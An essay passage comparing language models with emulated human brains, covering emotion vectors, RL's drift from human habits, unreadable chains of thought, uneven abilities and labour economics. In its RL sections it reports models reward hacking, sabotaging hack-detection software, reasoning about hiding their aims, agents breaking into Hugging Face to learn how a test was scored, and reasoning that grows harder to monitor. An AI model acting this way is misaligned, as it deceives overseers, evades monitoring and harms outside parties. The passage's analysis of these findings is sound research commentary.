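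The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. They repeated the test while adding an emotion vector to the model's activations as it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model's chance of picking an activity over an equally rated one would rise from 50 to 77 percent with the blissful vector and fall to 15 percent with the hostile one. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors affect how often the model resorts to blackmail or reward hacking.

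People are also drawn to things that feel blissful and put off by things that feel hostile, so the model has kept a humanlike link between emotion and choice. The test artificially changed the model's activity by a large amount, about half its typical size at those layers, so it doesn't show how much such vectors matter in ordinary conversation. The researchers don't claim that the model feels anything.

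The researchers also found no lasting mood in the model. The emotion vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the Assistant. The model can recover the Assistant's earlier state by looking back at earlier tokens. An insulted em would still be upset a minute later without rereading the insult, because its simulated brain would still be in a different state.

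### Memory, copies and reading

Other differences are obvious without looking inside a model. A language model's parameters don't change in use, so it keeps nothing from a conversation after the conversation ends, unless developers have added a way to store notes. An em would remember an angry customer the next day and might dread another one. Dehaene and Naccache count the lack of enduring episodic memory (memory of events in one's own life) and the lack of a body among the main differences between language models and people.

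A company can also run thousands of copies of one model at the same time, as it could with ems but not with people. But em copies would diverge as each remembered its own experiences, whereas copies of a language model differ only in the text they are processing.

Models are also trained on far more text than people read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for two hours a day over sixty years would read about 660 million words, or a little under 900 million tokens. The small models in AlKhamissi and colleagues' study were trained on more than 300 times as much, and leading models are trained on trillions of tokens. However, models don't need that much text to resemble the language network. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on about as much language as a child encounters predicted brain responses. In their own study, the additional training was associated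 with a worse match to human reading times.

### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considers the resemblance superficial. In *LLMs are not like you and me—and never will be*, he accepted that brains and neural networks both use hierarchies of feature detectors. He compared this similarity to that of cars and rockets, which both have passenger compartments but move their passengers differently. He argued that language models never acquire proper world models, which are internal models of how things work that a system can rely on when reasoning.

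Soon after GPT-5's release in August 2025, Marcus gave examples of mistakes that an educated adult could avoid with a quick search. Asked for British prime ministers with an R in their names, GPT-5 left out Winston Churchill, Tony Blair and Keir Starmer. An illustrated list of Canadian prime ministers dated one man's death before his birth. Marcus also cited illegal chess moves by models that had access to the rules.

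These examples vary in strength. Spelling questions are hard for a network that receives words as tokens instead of letters, regardless of how much it knows about politics. The errors also come from 2025 systems, and newer models may not repeat them. The chess example is stronger because knowing the rules is different from applying them reliably, and his main complaint was about reliability.

The workspace experiments count against Marcus's stronger claim, that a model is just "munging words together". A single internal change from France to China altered the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent together, which would be surprising if that claim were true. The model seems to hold some connected knowledge about countries and to use it in reasoning. But most of the wider set of swaps failed, so these experiments don't show that such knowledge is as dependable as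 Marcus requires. He also wrote that models are better at copying what a person might say than what the person would do. This fits the interview study, where models predicted people's survey answers much better than their choices with money.

### Concepts and procedures

The concept swaps and the emotion experiments are the best evidence that models share concepts with people. In both, researchers changed something with an ordinary human name, and the model's behaviour changed much as a person would expect. Brain scores give weaker support, because sensitivity to grammar and surprise could explain much of the match. The addition circuit, the automatic character counts, the growing mismatch with reading times and the lack of a lasting memory or mood suggest that models and people use different procedures. The J-space is only partly humanlike, because it divides deliberate from automatic processing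 but has no brain-like loops to sustain a thought.

Claim 3 therefore holds better for the concepts models use than for how they reason with them. An em would share both with the person it was copied from, so people could use their knowledge of human minds to anticipate its reasoning and its mistakes. With a language model, people can use that knowledge to predict fairly well which considerations will affect an answer, but much less well where the reasoning will go wrong. Asking the model how it reached the answer may not help, because it may describe how a person would have reached it.

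## What reinforcement learning changes

Language models share many concepts with people because those concepts help to predict human text. Reinforcement learning (RL) strengthens any behavior that earns a reward, even if no person would have thought of it. An em would learn a new job with a copy of a human brain, but a language model could get better at its job by losing the human habits it started with. This is a serious objection to comparing language models with ems, and its strength depends on how far, and in what direction, RL moves a model.

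### The reward and the penalty

Developers usually write the objective of RL as a reward minus a penalty for drift:

maximise E[*r*(*y*)] − β *D*(π‖π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model it started from, *y* is a reply, and *r*(*y*) is the reward for that reply. E is the average over replies that π produces. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appears in the pretraining formula. Here it compares two versions of one model, as the average of ln[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] over the same replies. β sets how much reward is subtracted for a given divergence.

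With unlimited training, the best possible model is

π*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Each reply keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Two replies with equal rewards get the same factor, so the odds between them don't change. Suppose a textbook proof and a bizarre proof are both correct, and the starting model produces the textbook one 300 times as often. The ideal RL-trained model does too. It gives fewer wrong answers but keeps the human preference between the right ones.

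The odds do change if the bizarre method scores higher. Suppose a checker rewards a computer program for the share of tests it passes. A conventional program passes 80 percent and a bizarre one passes them all, and the starting model is again 300 times as likely to produce the conventional one.

| β | Odds after ideal training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 246 to 1 for the conventional program |
| 0.1 | 41 to 1 for the conventional program |
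| 0.035 | About even |
| 0.01 | 1.6 million to 1 for the odd program |

With a large β, the model keeps writing programs as people do even though this scores lower, but with a small β, the same difference in score is enough to make it stop.

Developers often choose a very small β, and some drop the penalty altogether. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a value of 0.001. At that setting, if one method scores one percentage point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 22,000. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to recent drift. If training reached the ideal solution in every period, *n* periods would have the same effect as dividing β by *n*, and the run for one of its models, R1-Zero, lasted 26 periods. Real training doesn't get that far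 in 400 steps, but the penalty evidently slowed the drift more than it limited the total.

### Why RL may still stay close

RL can leave much of the original model in place even without a penalty for drifting from it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions and tool use, and their RL runs rewarded only success, with no drift penalty. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the RL-trained models had forgotten much less of what they could do before.

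Researchers studied the cause of forgetting in a small image experiment. A network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. Many different solutions were therefore perfect, and RL found one close to what the network already did. Fine-tuning on an arbitrary set of correct labels moved the network further away, and it lost more of its earlier skill at recognising pictures of clothing. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71 percent in the language models.

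The difference comes from the source of the training examples. In imitation training, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it, "The model never generates anything". Training moves the model towards the examples however unlikely it was to produce them. RL trains the model on its own attempts, so it mostly strengthens behaviour the model already sometimes showed. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing the correct labels closest to a network's existing behaviour and training the network to imitate them, and it forgot even less than with RL.

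RL may therefore preserve more of what a model learned from human text than training on new human-written answers does. But these experiments used small models and fairly short runs, and the principle applies only to choices among equally good solutions. If a model finds an alien method that scores better than the human one, the principle gives no reason to expect the human method to survive.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

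If RL only made models more consistent at things they could already do, their abilities would still come from human text. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. For example, a base model that solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time has a pass@1 of 10 percent, but with 64 tries it will almost certainly solve both. Suppose RL then makes it always solve one problem and never solve the other. The model is more useful because its pass@1 rises to 50 percent, but it can now solve only one of the problems, so its pass@64 falls to 50 percent.

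Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL-trained models solved more maths, programming and visual problems than their base models when each had one try, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 tries. In another run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell steadily.

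A model given many tries can also reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes on a set of school maths problems. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was properly reasoned. The base model also gave high probability to the solutions its RL-trained version wrote, which suggests that it could already produce solutions like them. Distillation from a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

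Later small-scale experiments have repeated the result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an experiment costing about three dollars in which the two curves crossed in the same way.

Yue and colleagues also tested a drift penalty with β set to 0.001. Single-try accuracy stayed about the same, but pass@128 got much worse. A small penalty therefore doesn't reliably protect the variety of solutions that the base model learned from people.

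There is a simple reason why RL might get stuck inside a model's existing abilities. In the method DeepSeek used, the model answers each question 16 times, and each answer gets a score of

*A* = (*r* − average *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

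Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got around this with partial credit. They invented a programming language for a puzzle in which players build factories that sort robots, so that no model could have seen solutions in its training text. A four-billion-parameter model solved none of one family of puzzles in 128 tries. The researchers first rewarded it for each test its program passed, then only for programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 percent of its programs fully worked. Then its accuracy jumped, and it eventually solved the whole family. On separate tasks that involved simulating bouncing balls, RL-trained models handled harder versions and some new combinations of skills but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of idea.

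Nobody can check everything in a base model's training data, so it is hard to rule out that the model had some version of a skill before RL. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by creating the data themselves. They trained a small network on a game of rewriting strings of letters. For example, if the rules allow *ae* to become *c* and *bc* to become *a*, then *bae* can shrink to *a* in two moves. They then used RL to reward the network for reaching a target letter, but made many problems too long to solve one move at a time within its 256-token limit.

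The original network solved 17.5 percent of 80 test problems even with 1,024 tries, and none of the 32 hardest. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 tries. It had begun to combine moves, turning *bae* straight into *a*, and it reused these shortcuts on later problems. The researchers knew every rule, so they could confirm that the shortcuts were valid. Training the network to imitate its own successful answers worked less well, because a successful answer may contain invalid steps that happened to be harmless, which imitation also copies. RL compares successes with failures, so it also discourages steps common in failures.

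Results are mixed for agents, which act over several steps with tools such as a search engine. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested questions where the result of one search is needed to choose the next. With 64 tries, the RL-trained agent solved five of 100 problems that the base agent never solved, and failed one that the base agent did solve. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22 percent of the time, though they call the result a substantial expansion. On maths problems, which were not part of the training, each agent solved three that the other did not. *KARL* (2026) reports a clearer gain. Its RL-trained search agent scored better in two tries than the base model did in 16.

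The disagreement probably comes largely from differences in training recipes. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying RL directly to a partly pretrained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that other studies find RL only sharpens performance because their models had already imitated correct solutions to the same questions. The length of RL training also matters. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, much of the early improvement came from putting answers in the expected format, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30 to 41 percent. RL usually selects among existing abilities, but it can build new ones if training runs long enough and the model's early attempts earn some reward.

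A new ability can still be humanlike, though. The network that learned to skip moves did what students do when they stop writing out every line of algebra. An em would also pick up skills that the person it was copied from never had. The comparison with ems is weaker if people couldn't follow the new methods.

### Reasoning without human examples

DeepSeek came close to testing this with R1-Zero. It skipped the usual imitation stage between pretraining and RL because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It rewarded the model only for correct answers in the right format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor.

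During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's answers got longer, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches. At one stage it started using the word "wait" much more often, including in a passage where it stopped partway through its algebra and started again. People do all of these things, and its base model's training data presumably included many accounts of people doing them. R1-Zero shows that RL can work without human demonstrations after pretraining, but its base model was still trained on human text.

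R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. Bilingual people mix languages too, so the mixing alone isn't alien. DeepSeek trained the successor model, R1, with an extra reward for sticking to one language, which made its reasoning easier to follow but slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek also gave R1 thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. Developers therefore put back some of the human appearance of a chain of thought.

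David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Rich Sutton want to move AI much further from imitating people. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), they argued that developers are running out of high-quality human data and that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They expect agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years, with rewards based on measurements of the world. A health agent might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. They noted that an AI that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits, and that only experiments could have corrected it.

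Silver and Sutton's mathematical example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more through RL. Their case is persuasive for mathematics, where a program can check each proof. It is weaker for work such as managing a team, where a measurable result is a poor substitute for what people want. Silver and Sutton would let users' feedback adjust the reward, which brings people back in as judges rather than as examples to copy.

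### Strange words

Some chains of thought are much stranger than a mix of languages. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* lists "vantage", "marinade" and "watchers" among the odd words that o3 used often. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a study of 14 models, found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and stray foreign characters before giving clear final answers. The Claude models' reasoning was notably easier to read.

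The strange text in a model's chain of thought could be a private code or clutter. A forum post gives evidence for each. Accuracy fell sharply when a model had to continue from only the readable parts of its reasoning, and reasoning was less readable on harder questions. But when the researcher sampled many answers to the same question, those with less readable reasoning were no more likely to be right. Removing text also leaves gaps in the reasoning, so the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model was using the strange words to reason. In the experiments in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, strange chains of thought usually still contained a little readable reasoning that was enough to solve the problem.

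A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post about these transcripts, thinks o3's language drifted because nothing in training rewarded a humanlike style. This is a simpler explanation than a code, which would have no use for the same word twice in a row. It also fits the RL objective, because a word that neither helps nor hurts the answer doesn't affect the reward, and with little or no penalty for drift, it can become more common by chance. A person's private notes can become unreadable to others in much the same way, though they don't usually end up looking like this.

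This drift doesn't increase with every new model. People who have compared transcripts found GPT-5.1's reasoning more humanlike than o3's. But Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found non-Latin script in 0.55 percent of the reasoning tokens of GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, up from 0.016 percent for GPT-5. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. Reasoning could become harder to monitor without any strange words, for instance if a model did more of its thinking before writing anything down. In either case, people become less able to follow a model's reasoning as they would a colleague's.

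### A bad character or an alien goal

RL can also change what a model tries to do, though the best-known experiment on such changes used imitation rather than RL. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o never did.

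In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar effect with RL. When they rewarded a reasoning model for giving wrong answers, it became hostile on other subjects too. They traced this kind of change in GPT-4o to a few patterns of internal activity. The most important one was also strongly active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

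These were deliberate attempts to make a model worse. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes something closer to an accident, in which a model learned to cheat during ordinary training. The model had read documents about reward hacking, and Anthropic then trained it with RL on real programming tasks that the company knew were open to cheating. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other situations. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about hiding its aims. When asked to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software in 12 percent of cases.

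Anthropic then changed a line in the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99 percent of the tasks, but bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. The actions and rewards were nearly the same in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. The new line changed what cheating implied about the character of whoever was doing it, just as a student who finds loopholes because the teacher asked for them isn't dishonest. The persona selection model predicts this result. It also predicts that training on insecure code has little effect on a model's character when users ask for that code.

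On that reading, RL had turned the model from one recognisable human type into another. This would disturb users, but it would fit the comparison with ems fairly well, since people would expect a cheat to be dishonest in other areas too, and they would be right.

Others read such results as signs of a goal that belongs to no human character. After Anthropic gave the cheating model standard training in polite conversation, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in many tasks where it acted as an agent. A two-faced employee might do the same, but so might a system that had learned to seek high scores and to be polite in conversation because politeness raised them. Few people care about a score that brings no money or praise. Anthropic's setup included documents about cheating and tasks chosen because they allowed it. These choices affected the size of the effect, so the experiment doesn't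 show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. An ambitious student might also want to see the marking scheme, but most students wouldn't commit a burglary to get it, and they would expect to be punished if they did. One would expect training that rewards scores to produce an interest in scoring strong enough to override such limits. But METR was studying an incident after the fact, so it had no comparison like Anthropic's change of instructions to separate the two explanations.

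OpenAI calls reasoning about scoring and oversight "metagaming", after players who choose moves using knowledge from outside the game. It considers such reasoning useful for a wide range of goals. A model might use it to work out what its graders intended if its aims are decent, or what they would miss if its aims are bad. OpenAI therefore warns that it may be hard to tell whether a model pursues the score for its own sake or as a means to something else. It adds that mentions of metagaming may disappear from a model's chain of thought as training continues, which would remove some of the evidence.

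### Byrnes on losing what imitation supplied

Byrnes, who argued that imitation can't teach a model to keep learning, thinks any AI that overcomes this limit will stop being humanlike. He makes the case in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a February 2026 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people. An AI that founded successful companies or invented new sciences wouldn't do so by luck, and Byrnes sees only two practical explanations for such feats. The AI might imitate skilled people, in which case it would also imitate their ordinary decency. Or it might have desires about the future and search for whatever actions would fulfil them.

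Byrnes thinks today's language models depend almost entirely on imitation, and he cites Yue and colleagues. The search for effective actions tends to produce ruthlessness unless someone finds a way to prevent it. A system trained to avoid lying learns to avoid getting caught, because an undetected lie gets the same reward as honesty. If language models stay mainly imitative, Byrnes expects some other kind of AI to overtake them. If developers make them far more inventive, they will do so through the same search, and the models will lose the protection against ruthlessness that imitation gave them.

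To show why, Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years. People in that position would develop new sciences, as humanity has done since the Stone Age. The models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up, so he thinks they would have to keep what worked, and the ideas they started with would matter less over the centuries.

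A commenter objected that most people aren't ruthless, even though they also search for effective actions, so a model that imitated people deeply enough might invent things as they do and keep their scruples. Byrnes credits those scruples to social instincts that evolution built into the brain, and he doesn't think language models have a learning process like the one those instincts guide. The commenter also pointed out that RL takes up a growing share of training, so older evidence that most ability comes from pretraining is now less reliable.

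Few developers publish how much computing they use for post-training relative to pretraining, but DeepSeek's figures show the share rising. Training R1 from its base model took about 147,000 GPU hours, or between 5 and 6 percent of the time spent on pretraining. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the company said that post-training used more than 10 percent as much computing as pretraining. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed roughly equal amounts for the two. The amount of computing is only a rough guide to how much training changes a model, since generating long answers can use a lot of computing while changing the model little.

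The formula for RL with a changing reference model makes Byrnes's dilution more precise. The preferences that a model gets from human text enter the result once, while any advantage in reward compounds every period, so even a tiny advantage eventually outweighs them. But if decent and ruthless behaviour earn the same reward, the original odds stay the same in the ideal case, however long training lasts. Byrnes's conclusion therefore depends on how often decency lowers a model's reward. This may happen quite often in tasks with checkable answers and careless graders, but developers can reduce the disadvantage by closing loopholes or penalising the ruthless conduct they can detect.

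An em's employer could also reward results and ignore how the em got them, and a person under that pressure may well start to cut corners. But the em would learn from its rewards with a copy of a whole human brain, including whatever makes people feel guilt or care about a colleague's opinion. A language model has learned what people write about guilt, and RL can weaken the influence of that learning wherever it lowers the model's score.

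## Uneven abilities compared with an all-round emulated worker

An em of a lawyer could do all the desk work that the lawyer can, including drafting contracts, remembering what a client said in March, noticing when a witness is hedging and asking a colleague when unsure. Her firm could replace her as soon as the em cost less than she did. This is why Hanson, who called ems an "all-or-nothing" technology in a post on Overcoming Bias, expected them to displace people quickly and other software to do so gradually. In his AI Impacts interview, he recalled that researchers in the 1960s thought a machine that could play chess could surely do anything, because they hadn't appreciated how many kinds of task there are.

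Claim 4 is that the new minds have all-round abilities like the lawyer's. People who doubt this of language models usually call their abilities "jagged", a word that became popular after a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 consulting tasks, those who used GPT-4 finished 12.2 percent more of the work, and did it 25.1 percent faster, than those who didn't. But on a business problem that the researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The tasks seemed similar in difficulty, so the researchers wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" between what the model could and couldn't do.

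### A battery of human tests

Models newer than GPT-4 are uneven too. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measured this unevenness with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its abilities. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human abilities by which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of the ten groups is worth 10 points.

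| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
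| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a draft read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

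The zero for memory storage matters most for a comparison with ems, because people learn most jobs by doing them. Developers work around this weakness by giving the model a very long text to read each time, such as all of a firm's code. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think this one is expensive and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context, such as the lawyer's memory of what her client said in March.

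They also warn that the total can mislead, since a model could score 90 and still have no lasting memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores so that strengths can't make up for weaknesses. Within working memory, for example, GPT-5 got 100 percent for text, 50 for linking sights and sounds, 25 for images and 0 for sound. The ordinary average is 43.8. A geometric average multiplies the scores and takes a root, so a single zero would make it zero. The paper gives 1.9, which implies it counted the zero as a tiny positive number. Which average is fairer depends on the job, since a copy editor, for example, doesn't need to remember sounds.

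### Mathematics, office work and puzzle games

Some models can now do research-level mathematics. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved longstanding open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about networks of points and lines.

Models do much worse at long office tasks. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests them on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim. The model must read the company's guidelines, find the right amount among messy receipts, match it to bank records, look up an employee's details in an old report and notice an email that arrives halfway through and changes the claim. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, earned 54.8 percent of the available credit but completed only 20.6 percent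 of the tasks. On the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person two minutes, it scored 83.5 percent.

The models could click, type and write code well enough. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort on recovering from mistakes. A competent office worker keeps track of constraints and new information, asks when unsure, and checks and corrects the work without being told, and an em of that worker would too.

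Newer scores are mixed. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that its largest model fully completed 21.2 percent of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which is barely an improvement. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) uses tasks with about nine subgoals that a model must complete in order. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent on it, but sometimes continued for more than 50 irrelevant steps after it had finished. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the leading score in November 2026, at 53.9 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

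ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something new. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1 percent in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

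This doesn't mean that Astra solved 62.7 percent of the games. The score for each level is

(human actions / model actions)²

with a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A player who solves a level with 1.4 times as many actions scores only 51 percent, so many ordinary people would also fall well short of 100. ARC Prize says that Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96 percent of levels.

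The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The 62.7 percent comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9 percent with another harness that preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already seen a similar jump with GPT-5.6 Sol, which did well in mathematics but at first did badly at these games. Its score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 percent when it could keep its reasoning between moves.

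François Chollet, who created the test, accepts such settings if they are available to all users and weren't made for this test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That seems right, since a person doesn't lose her train of thought after every move. But keeping notes through a game is much easier than remembering a client for a year, so the result has little bearing on the score of zero for memory storage.

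### A job with ten steps

A single weak ability can spoil a whole job. Suppose a job has ten independent steps, and a mistake on any of them ruins the result. A worker who gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the job about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). A model that gets nine steps right 99 percent of the time and the other one 20 percent of the time completes it about 18 percent of the time (0.99⁹ × 0.20). The model is better at nine of the ten steps but completes less than a third as many jobs.

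Making the model perfect at its nine good steps would raise its success rate only to 20 percent, while raising the weak step to 99 percent would bring the overall rate to 90 percent. Until then, the firm can give the weak step to the worker, and together they complete 87 percent of the jobs. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer based a theory of production on this kind of multiplication and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

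Real mistakes are less independent than this. OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 checkpoints per task. If Claude Opus 4.8 had passed each one independently with 54.8 percent probability, it would have completed a task about once in 11 million attempts. It completed one in five, so its successes were evidently concentrated in tasks that suited it. People also catch many of their own mistakes, so the worker's 60 percent is probably too low for someone who checks her work.

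METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. A model's 50 percent horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In late 2025, METR estimated this at 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but the model's 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes. If the model had made fatal mistakes at a constant rate per minute, its 80 percent horizon would have been about 93 minutes, because 0.5^(93/289) = 0.8. The much shorter estimate suggests that the kind of task mattered as well as its length, and that the model failed some short tasks and finished some long ones. Horizons have grown a lot since then. In 2026, METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and says its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

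The newest models are still not fully consistent. In November 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, the model would be right on about 91 percent of attempts. An employer who can't tell which answers are wrong still has to check them all.

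### Gradual and sudden replacement

A firm can use the model in the ten-step example once the firm can separate the steps. Different jobs have different weak steps, so models tend to take over work task by task. The em of a lawyer does every step as well as she does, so the firm doesn't have to divide up the job. Ems might not replace everyone at once either, because their cost would fall below high salaries before low ones. But if that cost halved every year, it would fall from a $400,000 salary to a $50,000 one in only three years.

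Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, offer an economic model in which replacement can happen either way. In their example, a firm needs coding and writing, and its competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average skills *a* and *b*:

*L* = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

The weaker skill largely determines competence. A coder with skills of 9 and 1 has a competence of 1.8 alone, and so does a writer with skills of 1 and 9. A firm with equal numbers of each has average skills of 5 and 5, and a competence of 5. An AI with 3 for both skills would therefore be more competent than any individual in the example but less competent than the firm. People's abilities are uneven too, but in different places, so people can make up for one another's weaknesses, while copies of one AI all have the same weaknesses.

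A million copies of one em would have this problem too, but a firm could combine many different people from the thousand or so clans in Hanson's scenario. Developers could also combine different language models, although *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) notes that most systems with several models use copies of the same one.

The formula can also describe a jagged AI, such as one with a coding skill of 20 and a writing skill of 1. Its competence alone is 1.9, and no improvement in coding could raise this above 2. A team with equal numbers of these AIs and human writers has a competence of 6.8, compared with 5 for the human team. Leaving costs aside, the firm therefore replaces its coders and keeps its writers. If the AI's writing skill then rises to 9, its competence alone becomes 12.4 and adding human writers would only lower it, so the improvement in the AI's weakest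 skill leads the firm to replace its writers too.

Imas and colleagues treat coordination, the ability to work well with others, separately from such skills. In their example, the best size for a firm is 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 workers, where *c* is their average coordination. This gives 6 workers when *c* is 0.75 and 34 when it is 0.95, with no upper limit once *c* reaches 1. AI below that threshold tends to displace people gradually inside mixed firms. Above it, large firms made up mostly of AI can outcompete human firms, and human employment can fall suddenly.

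Imas and colleagues think current models coordinate poorly, and cite research from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks. More recently, Anthropic said that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had directed over 1,000 copies for eight days and produced a working operating system. Anthropic chose this one demonstration, so it doesn't show how well such teams usually work. Imas and colleagues also stress that their scenarios follow from their model's assumptions and aren't forecasts.

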